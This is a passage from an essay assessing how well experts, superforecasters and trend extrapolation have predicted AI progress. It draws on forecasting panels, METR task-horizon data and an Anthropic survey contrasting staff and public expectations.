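The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest of these panels, which collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gave the experts' median forecast as a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened ten months later, in 2026. The early success does not strictly refute the forecast, but the experts can hardly have thought it likely so soon.

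The panel answered questions about the longer term in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. To count, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters said 2047. The experts' forecast gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it would arrive after 2065, under the same condition.

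Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations, but slowly. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been further off about recent progress, raised their rating about twice as much.

The record is good evidence that AI will pass tests sooner than panels expect, but thin evidence about how soon it will replace a profession. Similar forecasters expected AI's progress in mathematics much later than it came, but a computer can check a proof. Whole jobs involve customers, colleagues and vague instructions, and there the forecasters who expected little change so far have been right. The errors about mathematics therefore don't by themselves justify moving the panel's dates a decade or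 two earlier.

### Extending the line

The time horizons measured by METR offer a fair test of whether a forecaster would have done better by extending the trend than by using their own judgement. On 20 April 2026, the best AI system on METR's list could complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The panel's experts expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate of the trend since 2019. But horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate they would reach 5.8 hours by the end of December, close to Todd's forecast of six.

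On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, results had nearly reached the level the experts forecast for the whole year. Even the faster trend line would not have reached that level until September.

Todd gives a similar account of his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent can be as big a step as a rise from 10 percent to 20 percent, even though it looks trivial. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

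Trend lines also did well at predicting when AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) reported that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted ten to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. Nine months later, the institute's own test showed parity. The forecasting platform Metaculus (February 2026) extended its trend lines and projected that AI would pass its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal tournament on 5 September, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. One tournament is a small sample, but the win came much closer to the trend lines' date than to Silver's.

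Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* credits people who extend lines on graphs with having long predicted 2026 or 2027. They deserve some credit, but extending a line forecasts only the quantity on the graph's vertical axis. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their own research teams. For 80 percent success, the real tasks could be only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after some adjustments by Naam, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the METR trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

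Part of the gap doesn't undermine the forecast. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may do it up to ten times faster. And if real tasks lengthened as quickly as benchmark tasks, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, so AI at work would stay about 22 months behind AI on the benchmark. Naam's more serious finding is that between June and October, OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly than the trend. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the trend line will become useless as a guide to real work even while it remains accurate for the benchmark. But five months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will continue.

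The trend may also be accelerating. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR thought that by October 2026 AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending could explain much of it. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward by five months in response. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027.

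### Errors that lean one way

Suppose three forecasters predict when something will happen, and it happens four, five and six years earlier than they said. Their forecasts were poor, but nearly all of the error is shared, so subtracting five years from each would have brought them all within a year. Now suppose the event comes five years early for one forecaster, on time for the second and five years late for the third. Their average error is zero, so shifting all three forecasts by the same amount wouldn't help. The first kind of error is a bias, which people can learn from, whereas real unpredictability would look like the second kind, with errors scattered in all directions.

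The errors in Todd's scorecard look like bias. Three of his own formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the two that missed were both much too slow. The panels also mostly erred on the slow side. This is encouraging for forecasting, because a forecaster with better habits and no secret information would have come much closer to predicting the events of 2025 and 2026.

The questions were not independent, however. Benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue all rose faster than expected, largely because progress sped up after 2024. If that speed-up was a surprise, the forecasters may have made one unlucky guess that was counted six times, as a single storm could make a weather forecaster underestimate rainfall in six neighbouring villages. It would take several separate episodes to tell bias from bad luck, and AI forecasting has had perhaps two or three since 2022. The Olympiad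 forecasts are another of these episodes, and they missed in the same direction, which supports the case for bias.

Over a longer period, forecasts have erred in both directions. Good and Simon expected machine intelligence decades too early, and most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were also too early. Professionals forecasting from 2022 to 2025 then expected progress too late. The earlier errors may well have caused the later ones, because sensible forecasters in 2022 knew AI's long history of broken promises and made their forecasts more cautious. Correcting for a bias works only while the bias lasts, so shifting every forecast earlier now will help only if forecasters keep expecting progress too late.

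The panel data also contain some real uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. An expert's stated range therefore leaves out half of the variance, and a range that included the disagreement would be about 1.4 times as wide. Some of the disagreement would disappear if people shared what they know. Nobody can say how much, but Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a test now under way. AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters. If they soon level off, people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee about world events. If they keep improving, much of what looked like chance was human error. The essay gives the second outcome a probability of about 70 percent.

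A forecast can also get the date wrong but the outcome right. The researchers who said 2054 were right that AI would solve a famous problem in mathematics. The Illinois paper was wrong about the outcome itself. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists, another of the ledger's four misses, has also been wrong about the outcome so far. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them.

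Someone who prepares for the right event on the wrong date may have a useful but unfinished plan, while preparing for the wrong event leaves them with a plan for something else. But "right, only early" can excuse any failed forecast, so it needs a limit, such as Todd's rule for company leaders. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. This is correctly listed in the ledger as a miss. Eighteen months later, Claude was writing about 80 percent of the code at Anthropic and much less elsewhere, so the forecast looks too early for Anthropic and wrong for the world as a whole.

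### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

In August 2026, Anthropic asked a representative sample of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees the same questions about AI, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do, especially on difficult tasks. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reported that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional.

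The staff and the public disagreed about almost everything after that. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, but only 5 percent of American workers thought the same about their own work. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of the public believed AI would never be able to do it, while at most 2 percent of the staff believed this about any task.

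Since the groups see the present in much the same way, they must disagree mainly about the rate of change. A small difference in the expected rate can lead people to very different forecasts, even if they agree about the present. Suppose two people agree that AI can handle a three-hour task today, but one expects that length to double every four months and the other every year. In four years, the first expects it to be 256 times as long as the second does.

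Anthropic's staff may know better, because they use unreleased models every day and have watched earlier ones improve. They also work for a company whose value depends on those expectations, and people who doubt that AI will get much better are less likely to apply to work there. Experience explains some of the gap but apparently not most of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 percent expected it to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who had never tried it and 96 percent of Anthropic's staff. Even regular users in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do only 40 percent of their own work, while the staff's average was 75 percent.

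Opinion outside the company is moving towards the staff's. In September, the pollsters repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery in a survey of 7,613 adults, and the public's figure had risen from 39 to 44 percent. A clearer test will come before 2030, because nine in ten of the staff and 38 percent of the public expect AI to be able to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027.
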